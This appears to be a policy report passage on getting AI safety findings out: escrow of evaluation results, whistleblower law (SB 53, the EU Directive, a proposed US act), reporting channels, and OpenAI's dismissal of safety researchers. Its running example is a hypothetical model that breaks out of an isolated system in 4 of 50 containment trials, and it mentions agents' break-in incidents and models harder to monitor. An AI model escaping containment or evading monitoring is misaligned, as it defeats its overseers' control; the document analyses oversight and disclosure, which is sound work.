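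If any three of the five shares are enough to release the report, it can still come out when two holders are blocked. The evaluators should choose holders so that no single court, funder or employer can stop more than two of them. For example, they could use a university library, a newspaper and a law firm in three different countries, plus two nonprofits with different donors. The holders should not all use the same storage software, because one security flaw could then expose all five shares.

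### Proposals for AI

As of December 2026, there is no public record of anyone placing an AI developer's evaluation results or incident logs in escrow with a release trigger. Some insiders may have left such material with Psst, which keeps deposits confidential.

The closest proposal to escrow is by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. If a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, claimed that an advanced model was safe but its evidence was too dangerous to publish, a confidential panel of five to seven academics and government institute staff would examine the evidence and publish a statement on whether it was adequate. The pilot would cover at most five papers per conference. The plan covers verification and custody, but it has no trigger for making the evidence public later. It also applies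 only to papers that developers choose to submit. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that qualified reviewers are few and that some have ties to the companies under review, which would also make independent escrow holders hard to find.

Proposals for incident logs mostly leave the logs with the developer or give outsiders only hashes, which can't restore a deleted log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) asks developers to store detailed activity logs and be ready to share them with investigators, but a developer can still keep them secret by refusing. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes software that regularly sends hashes of an agent's records to an escrow, for use in insurance claims. The software must open a session with the escrow before the agent can use its tools. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* also puts only hashes and similar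 commitments in its external layer.

A practical first step would be to build on California's rule on redacted safety documents, which already requires developers to keep the unredacted versions. A legislature could also require developers to deposit those versions with an independent holder, and set a date for releasing any passage that no longer needs protection.

### Legal limits

A confidentiality contract usually forbids giving information to any third party, including an escrow holder, so an evaluator may break the contract just by making a deposit, even if the holder never opens it. An outside evaluator can avoid this by negotiating a right to deposit, with the holder and the conditions for release named in the contract. Employees rarely have that option, and whether they may lawfully deposit documents depends on whistleblower law.

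Trade secret law creates a separate risk for the holder. In the United States, a company can sue someone who discloses its trade secrets knowing they came from a person with a duty to keep them confidential. A developer might argue that its model's failure rate is a trade secret because competitors could learn from it. The contract should therefore state that the test's basic results are not trade secrets.

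Holders can also be sued for defamation. Callisto's staff can't see the names that users enter, partly because lists of alleged perpetrators lead to lawsuits. Ayres and Unkovic think US law would probably protect an escrow that passes complaints to the proper authorities, but warn that sending complaints to the media might weaken that protection. Publishing an evaluation's trial records along with its conclusion would help the holder show that the conclusion is true.

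The University of California won its case over the Brown and Williamson papers, but it had never promised the company that it would keep them secret. A holder that has signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer is in a weaker position. A federal injunction against the evaluator can also bind the evaluator's agents and anyone who knows of the order and helps to break it, so one lawsuit might stop every holder in the country. The order is harder to enforce against holders abroad, though the court could still punish an evaluator who helped them.

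A court can also order a holder to turn over a deposit, which might reveal who made it. Psst tells users that legal privilege protects them. Privilege generally covers what a client tells a lawyer to get advice, but a company report doesn't become privileged just because an employee gives a lawyer a copy. A holder with only one share of a key has less to reveal, although a court could order several holders to combine their shares.

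Classified findings don't belong in a private escrow, because giving them to someone without authorisation can be a crime. Encrypting the file or splitting its key is not a safe way around the law. A government evaluator could instead leave a classified report with an inspector general or a legislative committee cleared to receive it, and agree on a date for reviewing whether it still needs to be secret. Officials could still block the report's release, because the holder could not publish it until they declassified it.

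## Legal protection for employees who disclose safety findings

An employee who leaves a safety finding with an escrow holder, or sends it to a regulator, may break a confidentiality agreement and risk dismissal. Whistleblower laws protect some insiders from retaliation when they report wrongdoing or danger. Legislators wrote most of these laws to expose fraud and other lawbreaking, so the laws are often poorly suited to AI safety findings.

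### The parts of a whistleblower law

An employee can lose protection by falling outside any one part of the law:

- People covered: some laws protect only employees, while others include contractors, former staff or volunteers.
- Subject matter: most US laws cover reports that somebody broke a law, and a few also cover reports of danger.
- Standard of belief: the employee usually needs a reasonable belief, so an honest and sensible mistake does not cost them protection.
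- Recipients: a law may protect a report to a regulator but not the same report to a newspaper.
- Remedies: these can include getting the job back, lost pay and legal costs.
- Burden of proof: employers rarely admit to retaliation, so a case can depend on which side has to prove the reason for a dismissal.

A narrow definition of who is covered can defeat a large share of claims. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. According to the paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), the legislators who wrote Sarbanes-Oxley later complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010.

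A recent dispute at OpenAI shows why the burden of proof matters when outsiders can't tell who is right. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after the executive objected to a product launch. OpenAI says the firing was unrelated to the objection and alleges that the executive sexually discriminated against a male employee, which the executive denies.

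### Dangers that break no law

Suppose an evaluator employed by an AI developer runs a containment test, which checks whether a model can break out of an isolated computer system. The model breaks out in 4 of 50 trials, and managers keep using it inside the company. The evaluator tells a regulator and, two months later, a journalist. The developer then dismisses the evaluator.

A developer whose model fails a containment test may not have broken any law, because no general US statute requires a model to pass one. If so, a statute that protects only reports of violations does not protect an employee who discloses the failure. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which says that "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated" (quoted by LawAI,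 a legal research group).

Some existing laws protect employees who report dangers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only by government employees. A separate law for employees of federal contractors uses the same phrase, so it might protect employees of an AI developer with government contracts, though how far it applies beyond work on those contracts is uncertain. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect whistleblowers at contractors when a federal employee orders the reprisal (Congressional Record (2026)). New York's labour law also protects employees who report dangers when no law has been broken, which is unusual for a state law.

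New AI statutes have narrowed the gap in protection by creating duties that employees can report a developer for violating. Under California's SB 53, for instance, a large developer must follow its own published safety framework. If the framework promised to suspend any model that failed a containment test, an evaluator could report the continued use of such a model as a violation, but a developer can avoid that risk by leaving the promise out of its framework.

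The table compares SB 53, the EU's Whistleblower Directive and the proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| | SB 53 | EU Directive | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors and volunteers | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
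| Subject matter | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | AI-related violations of federal law; security gaps; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| Recipients | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain colleagues | Internal channels and authorities; the public under some conditions | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain colleagues |
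| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees, plus those under other state laws | Set by national law, including compensation | Job back, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
| Burden of proof | Employee shows the report contributed to the penalty; employer must then show it would have acted anyway | Employer must justify the penalty once the employee shows a report and some harm | Same as SB 53 |

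### California's SB 53

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a violation of it. If an employee reports a catastrophic risk that involves no violation, the law protects them only if they are a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a critical safety incident.

LawAI considers the definition of a covered employee ambiguous. The evaluator would probably qualify because their job is to test containment, but an infrastructure engineer might not. It is also unclear whether all the OpenAI staff who saw evidence of the agents' message board would have qualified.

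The subject matter is a bigger obstacle, because the evaluator needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control as one route to catastrophe, but the evaluator would still have to connect the four breakouts to a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion. That connection is difficult to make if the model only reached another computer in the same building.

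Protection also depends on which regulator receives the disclosure. The California Labor Code's *§ 1107.1* (2025) protects a covered employee's disclosure to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not name the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. An evaluator who sent the result there would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires a suspected violation. Neither law clearly protects the later conversation with the journalist.

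Critics say late amendments weakened the bill. The California Legislature's analysis lists the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. "Illusion" goes too far for safety staff who report to the right office, but it is fair for a contractor who runs the same test. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the law for lacking a proper time limit for claims and a proper set of remedies.

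SB 53 has some practical strengths. A court can order a developer to stop retaliating, and under the California Labor Code that order stays in force during an appeal. Employers must also give staff written notice of their rights every year and ask them to acknowledge it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

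A draft federal law could remove the employee protections in SB 53, along with its other rules. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on AI model development, including California's, for three years.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, whether or not the company pays them. This protection is much broader than SB 53's and could include an outside evaluator with unpaid access to a model.

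The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The evaluator could therefore report that the developer had kept using the model without fixing the containment failure. If the model has never been on the market, the Act's exclusion for research prototypes might apply, and there might be no breach. The Directive allows for a reasonable mistake about this, because the evaluator needs only reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and within the Directive's scope.

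The Directive can also protect the disclosure to the journalist. One route is to report to the authorities first and wait up to three months, or six in complicated cases, for appropriate action. The evaluator went public after two months, which would be too early for this route. They could still qualify if they reasonably believed there was an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that the regulator was unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because it was colluding with the developer. Four breakouts in a test might not count as imminent danger, but a model that was still active on outside computers probably would.

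Each EU country applies the Directive through its own law, so it offers little protection to an evaluator who works in San Francisco for a US company.

### The proposed US act and the defence bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it.

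The evaluator might qualify in two ways under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Act covers any security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology "by theft or other means", so the containment failure might count if the model could have copied its own weights to an outside server. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, though the danger does not have to reach SB 53's catastrophic threshold.

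Gitau and colleagues want to delete the bill's words about an appropriate response. They say the phrase is new to federal whistleblower law and would make employees prove both the danger and the company's poor handling of it. An employer could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. The burden may be lighter than they fear, because the bill protects an employee who reasonably believes a violation occurred, even if they are wrong. But the phrase could still leave an employee unprotected if they contact a regulator an hour after the test, before managers have had time to respond.

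The bill would let the evaluator seek reinstatement and double back pay. The evaluator would first file a complaint with the Labor Department and could go to court if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but the Labor Department complaint follows the procedures of an aviation law with a 90-day deadline. Someone who relied on the six-year limit could miss that deadline and lose the claim.

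Double back pay may also leave out much of what an AI employee earns. Self-reported data cited by Gitau and colleagues put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in company shares or similar equity. For a year out of work, double back pay would be about $557,000 if it covered only salary and $1.1 million if it also covered equity. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity that an employee has not yet earned, so the bill should specify whether it does. Gitau and colleagues also recommend protecting visa holders, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

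The bill would give outside evaluators less protection. It defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for work, but METR, for example, took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. The bill would probably not apply if a developer cut off an unpaid evaluator's access after the evaluator reported to a regulator. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

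In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists an amendment by the two senators, number 6115, on June 24. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote without adopting it. The original already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment strengthened it by adding them.

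Whether the protections survived in the final bill is unconfirmed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated December 8, lists no AI whistleblower provision under procurement or research, but one could appear in its many other parts. Employees should not rely on the protections unless they have found them in a signed law.

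### Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

A confidentiality agreement bars an employee from revealing certain information, while a non-disparagement agreement bars criticism of the company, even criticism that contains no secrets. An evaluator who signed both could not publish the containment result or tell a reporter that the company was careless about safety.

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After press coverage that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned equity and released most former employees from the agreement. The coverage brought about these changes without a court ruling, but it was possible only because someone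 had refused to sign and others had told reporters about the terms.

Kokotajlo was one of the 13 people behind the Right to Warn letter, which asked AI companies for four commitments:

- Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away earned financial benefits because of it.
- Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
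- Let current and former employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last commitment would have covered the evaluator's conversation with the journalist if the regulator had failed to act. But the letter created no legal duty, and a company that accepted its principles could later change its policy.

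A contract can silence people even when a court would refuse to enforce it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office found that broad confidentiality terms discourage reporting because employees don't know the terms are unenforceable. The proposed federal act would stop employers from using contracts to take away employees' rights, but would not penalise employers for writing such contracts.

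US securities law goes further. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can punish a company for such an agreement without showing that the agreement silenced anyone. It brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 fiscal year, and one led to an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues concede that companies still write such terms despite this enforcement.

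The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, but only to communication with the SEC. It could help the evaluator if the developer had told investors that its models always passed containment tests, but it would not protect a report to an AI regulator that concerned only the danger. SB 53 comes closer to filling this gap because it forbids developers from even making a contract that prevents a covered employee from sending a protected report, though an agreement not to talk to journalists can still be valid.

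### What an employee may take

A regulator will take the evaluator's disclosure more seriously if it includes the test records, but no general US rule allows an employee to copy company files. The proposed act protects only a "lawful act" of providing information and gives no separate right to take documents. An employee could therefore be right about the danger and still face a legal claim over how they obtained the evidence.

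A 2016 federal law protects people from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not cover disclosures to a journalist, and it may not cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law. It also does not excuse someone who accesses files without permission.

When employers sue over copied documents, US courts often weigh how the employee got them, who received them and whether the employee could have preserved the evidence in a less intrusive way. An evaluator who copies their own summary of the 50 trials and gives it to a lawyer is in a much stronger position than one who downloads a whole shared drive. The employee should show a lawyer the confidentiality agreement before copying anything.

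Sometimes it is safest for the evaluator to leave the files where they are and give a regulator the title, date and location of each one, so that the regulator can demand them from the company. This avoids a dispute over copying, but it works only if the regulator has the power to demand documents and the company doesn't delete them first. The evaluator should never take the model's weights, passwords, customers' personal data or the exact method the model used to escape, because none of these is needed to show that the model failed.

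The EU's rule is clearer. Under the Directive, a whistleblower is not liable for acquiring the information they report, unless acquiring it was itself a crime, such as hacking. They also do not break a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach.

### Objections to broad protection

Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets, and OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes balancing that interest against useful disclosures as one of the main difficulties in writing these laws. A report on the containment test could reveal how capable an unreleased model is. Protecting only reports made to officials reduces this risk, but the proposed US act protects reports to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and some offices may handle technical secrets poorly. A law could require officials to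 keep the trade secrets confidential without letting the company block the report.

Public disclosure is harder to justify because it is irreversible. That is a good reason not to protect someone who posts a model's escape method online, but a weaker reason not to protect someone who reveals that the model escaped in 4 of 50 trials. Gitau and colleagues would protect going public only if the danger was serious and imminent, or if using official channels had failed, would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. They would exclude classified information.

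Federal employees in the United States already have some legal protection for going directly to the public, although such protection has been called unprecedented there. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from some flights. An evaluator at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could try to rely on the same law, the Whistleblower Protection Act. But the Act does not protect disclosures that another statute specifically forbids, and a federal statute makes it a crime for officials to reveal companies' trade secrets without authorisation.

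Employers also worry that someone who expects to lose their job for poor work could report a safety problem to make the dismissal look like retaliation. A proposal by Gitau and colleagues would add to this concern by having courts presume retaliation if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report. The employer could answer with evidence from before the report, such as a poor performance review. The employee would also need to reasonably believe the danger was real. The EU Directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

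In the US, an employer can also argue that it dismissed the evaluator for talking to the journalist, not for contacting the regulator. A court might well believe this if the employer had ignored the regulator's involvement for two months and acted the day after the article appeared. In that case, having made a protected report would do little to save the evaluator's job. SB 53 and the proposed act also don't list outside AI safety organisations as recipients, such as the one that allegedly received material before OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals.

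## Where insiders' reports go and what happens to them

Whistleblower law can protect an evaluator who reports a failed containment test, but whoever receives the report decides what happens next. In a hypothetical test, a model breaks out of its isolated system in 4 of 50 trials. A manager told of this might fix the fault within a week, or a regulator might make the developer stop using the model. Either channel would have worked, but the public would still not know about the breakouts.

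### Six places to send a report

| Channel | Who reads the report | Does anonymity hold? | What the reader can do | Where the finding ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | One person, then perhaps executives | No | Fix the fault, stop the test or do nothing | Inside the company |
| Internal hotline | Compliance staff or lawyers | Partly, since details can identify the author | Investigate and advise executives | Inside the company |
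| Board committee | Directors | Partly | Question executives, recommend a delay | Inside the company |
| Regulator | Officials | Usually, if the channel accepts anonymous reports | Demand documents, investigate, impose fines | Government files, unless a public case follows |
| Legislature | Members and their staff | Depends on the office | Publish letters, hold hearings | Public if a member chooses |
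| Journalist | A reporter and editors | Usually, but the company may trace the source | Publish | Public, often without the test records |

A manager can act fastest but may also be responsible for the problem. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from House Democrats about two OpenAI employees who warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. The employees said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. According to the letter, which cites the New York Times, executives defended the quick pace of testing as necessary to meet release dates. The lawmakers also say OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

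A hotline can hide the reporter's name, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on the investigation. But if only five people saw the containment results, the company can still narrow the reporter down to those five.

Directors can overrule a manager. In 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board on critical safety decisions, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Such a committee gets most of its information from the executives it oversees and has no general duty to publish what employees tell it.

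The EU's AI Office has a reporting tool built for AI insiders. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that it opened in late November 2025 to people with a professional link to a developer, including contractors and shareholders. They can attach documents and write in any official EU language. A secure inbox lets them answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. This is useful because officials may have to drop an anonymous tip if they can't question the sender. Anyone without a professional link has to use a separate channel, the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, and give their name and contact details.

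For the anonymous tool's first eight months, the people who used it had no legal protection against retaliation. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that those safeguards would start only in August 2026. The AI Office can now investigate and fine developers, but reporting a finding to the office does not make it public.

Regulators can also receive more tips than they can handle. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year. It cites an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sift them, which would mean about 500 or more tips per employee per year. The SEC paid awards to 47 people that year, but awards often come years after a tip, so the two figures don't give a success rate.

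A legislator can put a finding on the record without the company's consent. Twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on October 29, 2026, and published them. Their party was in the minority, so they could not issue a subpoena to force an answer.

Journalists can publish too, but the company may look for their source. OpenAI reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, then gave it news articles to work out who had seen the leaked information (AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*). An evaluator who gives a reporter exact sentences from an internal report makes that search easier. News stories also rarely include the underlying test records, so readers might learn that the model escaped but be unable to check how the evaluator scored the trials.

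### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the reporting process. They left a field blank when the evidence was thin, so many results are ranges. For example, 17 people definitely faced retaliation and three more may have, giving a retaliation rate of 57–67%.

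| Outcome | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Faced retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Faced harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |

Whistleblowers often reported internally first and went outside the organization when that failed. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. In at least 40% of cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on a report, which was about as common as fearing retaliation.

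Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two were later exposed. Beri and Baker think anonymous reporting is undercounted, because a named person makes a better news story and is more likely to appear on a list.

The same bias affects other results. Everyone in the sample spoke up and became well known for it, so the study can't show how many people stayed silent or sent a report that nobody read. Retaliation may be overrepresented, since it attracts publicity, or underrepresented, if it silenced people before they became known. Even if the sample were representative, it has only 30 cases, so the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere from about 39% to 81%. "Outside the organisation" includes regulators as well as reporters, so the 83% does not measure how many findings became public.

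Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips and pay rewards, as the SEC does. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalty. A reward tied to a penalty gives little to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. It also rewards reports that lead to enforcement, whether or not the regulator publishes the finding.

### Cases from AI and technology companies

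AIWI, the AI whistleblower group, has found more than 70 cases in AI and technology and published 22 of them. AIWI's *Case Studies* covers six in which the insiders are known:

- Daniel Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn group influenced California's SB 53.
- Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla internally, then to regulators and the press. AIWI lists a recall of two million vehicles among the outcomes.
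- Jack Poulson objected to a Google product that could have assisted authoritarian surveillance, and Google ended it.
- Timnit Gebru raised the risks of language models at Google. The dispute led to public scrutiny and internal policy changes.
- Frances Haugen disclosed harms from Facebook's algorithms and influenced EU and UK legislation.
- Shane Jones warned Microsoft, then regulators and the public, about violent images from its image generator. Microsoft changed the product, and Jones still worked there when AIWI published the case.

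Four of the six cases began with an internal report. AIWI concludes that every case affected the company, but this is weak evidence about the average report, because a report that changed nothing is less likely to become a known case.

AIWI also tracked 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 of them as related to AI safety. Each case involved from one to more than 30 insiders, and in most cases the press was the main route to the public record. After Reuters published an internal Meta policy that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, Meta revised the policy and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. More than 30 current and former xAI workers described requests to its chatbot Grok for child sexual abuse material.

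According to AIWI, these 16 anonymous disclosures outnumbered the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. That doesn't prove anonymous reporting is growing, because AIWI selected both sets and counted any suitable news story with unnamed sources. Several of the 16 also aren't about safety findings. For example, one concerns a stalled data centre project and another the departure of xAI's founders.

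### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

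OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three fired researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a public statement, the company alleged "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). It denied that it dismisses anyone for raising concerns.

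The researchers replied on October 8 in posts on X and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way Korbak communicated with METR | Talking to METR was the job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
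| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details and kept managers informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | Had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened one message by accident and reported this within minutes |

Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three of them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They deny leaking to The Information for an article about models that are harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

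Constantin recounts later reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones during its investigation and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and was one of the outside investigators of the break-in. Many people use this setting routinely, though it may look suspicious. It also deletes messages that could have shown whether the researchers shared anything confidential.

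The public still doesn't know what information the three shared, if any, or which rules OpenAI thinks they broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had a legitimate reason to protect it, since attackers could use such details. OpenAI may also be limiting what it says about former employees for legal reasons. But without specifics, outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that the policies were clear.

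The timing of the dismissals made people suspicious. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed giving evaluators "employee-like access". On September 29, the company signed the White House accord, which included a pledge on outside auditors and evaluators. The dismissals came two days later. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by people who help AI whistleblowers, treats them as contradicting those promises. The dismissals could also have concluded an investigation that began earlier.

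No known finding disappeared because of the dismissals. METR and Redwood's report had already come out in August, so any suppression would have affected later work. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The researchers' fear is that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to shut evaluators out, which becomes less plausible if those contracts give evaluators broad access.

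Earlier dismissals don't settle the question either. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reports that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for alleged leaking. This suggests that the company enforced confidentiality before the Hugging Face dispute, but both men had worked on safety. A better comparison would be with product engineers who had mishandled equally sensitive information. If OpenAI only warned those engineers, Martin's double standard test would count against the company.

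### Employees whose job is to talk to evaluators

An outside evaluator depends on someone inside the company to find records, explain them and point out what is missing. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI staff helped the investigators find out that their first transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. An employee who fears being fired for saying too much may answer only the exact question asked. The evaluator may then never learn that the records are incomplete, and the company would not have to redact anything from the final report to keep the missing material out.

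These employees have little legal protection when they speak to an evaluator. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgment on whether the dismissals were right. His legal point applies more strongly to someone who sends secrets to an organisation they chose than to someone the company assigned to work with its evaluator.

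Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and they ask it to set out how employees may work with outside groups. A short written authorisation would help both sides. It could name the evaluator, list what the employee may share without asking, and identify a manager who must answer other requests within a day. Employees and evaluators could use a company messaging system that keeps a record, with a separate confidential channel for complaints about the company itself. In a dispute, everyone could check what the employee had sent and whether the rules allowed it.

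### Published reporting policies

In October 2024, OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns, in which it offers employees an anonymous hotline and promises not to retaliate. In its safety policy from the same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and a route for taking reports to the board. This channel is for breaches of the policy rather than for any safety concern.

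In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers that had published its full whistleblowing policy. That year AIWI began a campaign, Publish Your Policies, to get the others to do the same. AIWI also wants companies to release evidence that their whistleblowing systems work, such as the number of reports they receive and the outcomes. SB 53 has since required large developers in California to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but it doesn't require them to publish the policy that governs it.

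When a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, lawyers can spot loopholes and employees can read the rules without leaving a trace on the company's network. Publication doesn't ensure that managers follow the rules. OpenAI was the most open of the seven companies about its policy, yet three of its safety researchers say they don't know which rule they broke. Companies would reveal more by also publishing figures on outcomes, especially the number of employees who left within a year of making a report.

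### Confidential advice

Advice services can help an insider choose a channel before sending anything. AIWI's Third Opinion lets people clarify a concern securely and anonymously. The evaluator in the containment test could use it to ask, without naming the developer, how serious it is for a model to escape in 4 of 50 trials. AIWI's Contact Hub connects insiders with lawyers who work for free, and other organisations offer grants for legal costs.

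Insiders may need advice because reporting is stressful. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in which half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. They suggest that a government whistleblower office include an advice service, partly because employees may not know whether they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. There is little evidence on how often such advice changes what people do. Getting advice also leaves the finding secret unless the insider decides to take it further.

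### What aviation does differently

On December 1, 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but nothing went on the public record and the warning did not reach the other airline's crew.

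The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Its analysts read each report, contact the person who filed it if they need more detail, and remove identifying information. They alert the FAA to urgent hazards and publish many of the anonymised reports in a searchable database.

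Pilots who unintentionally break a rule and report it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

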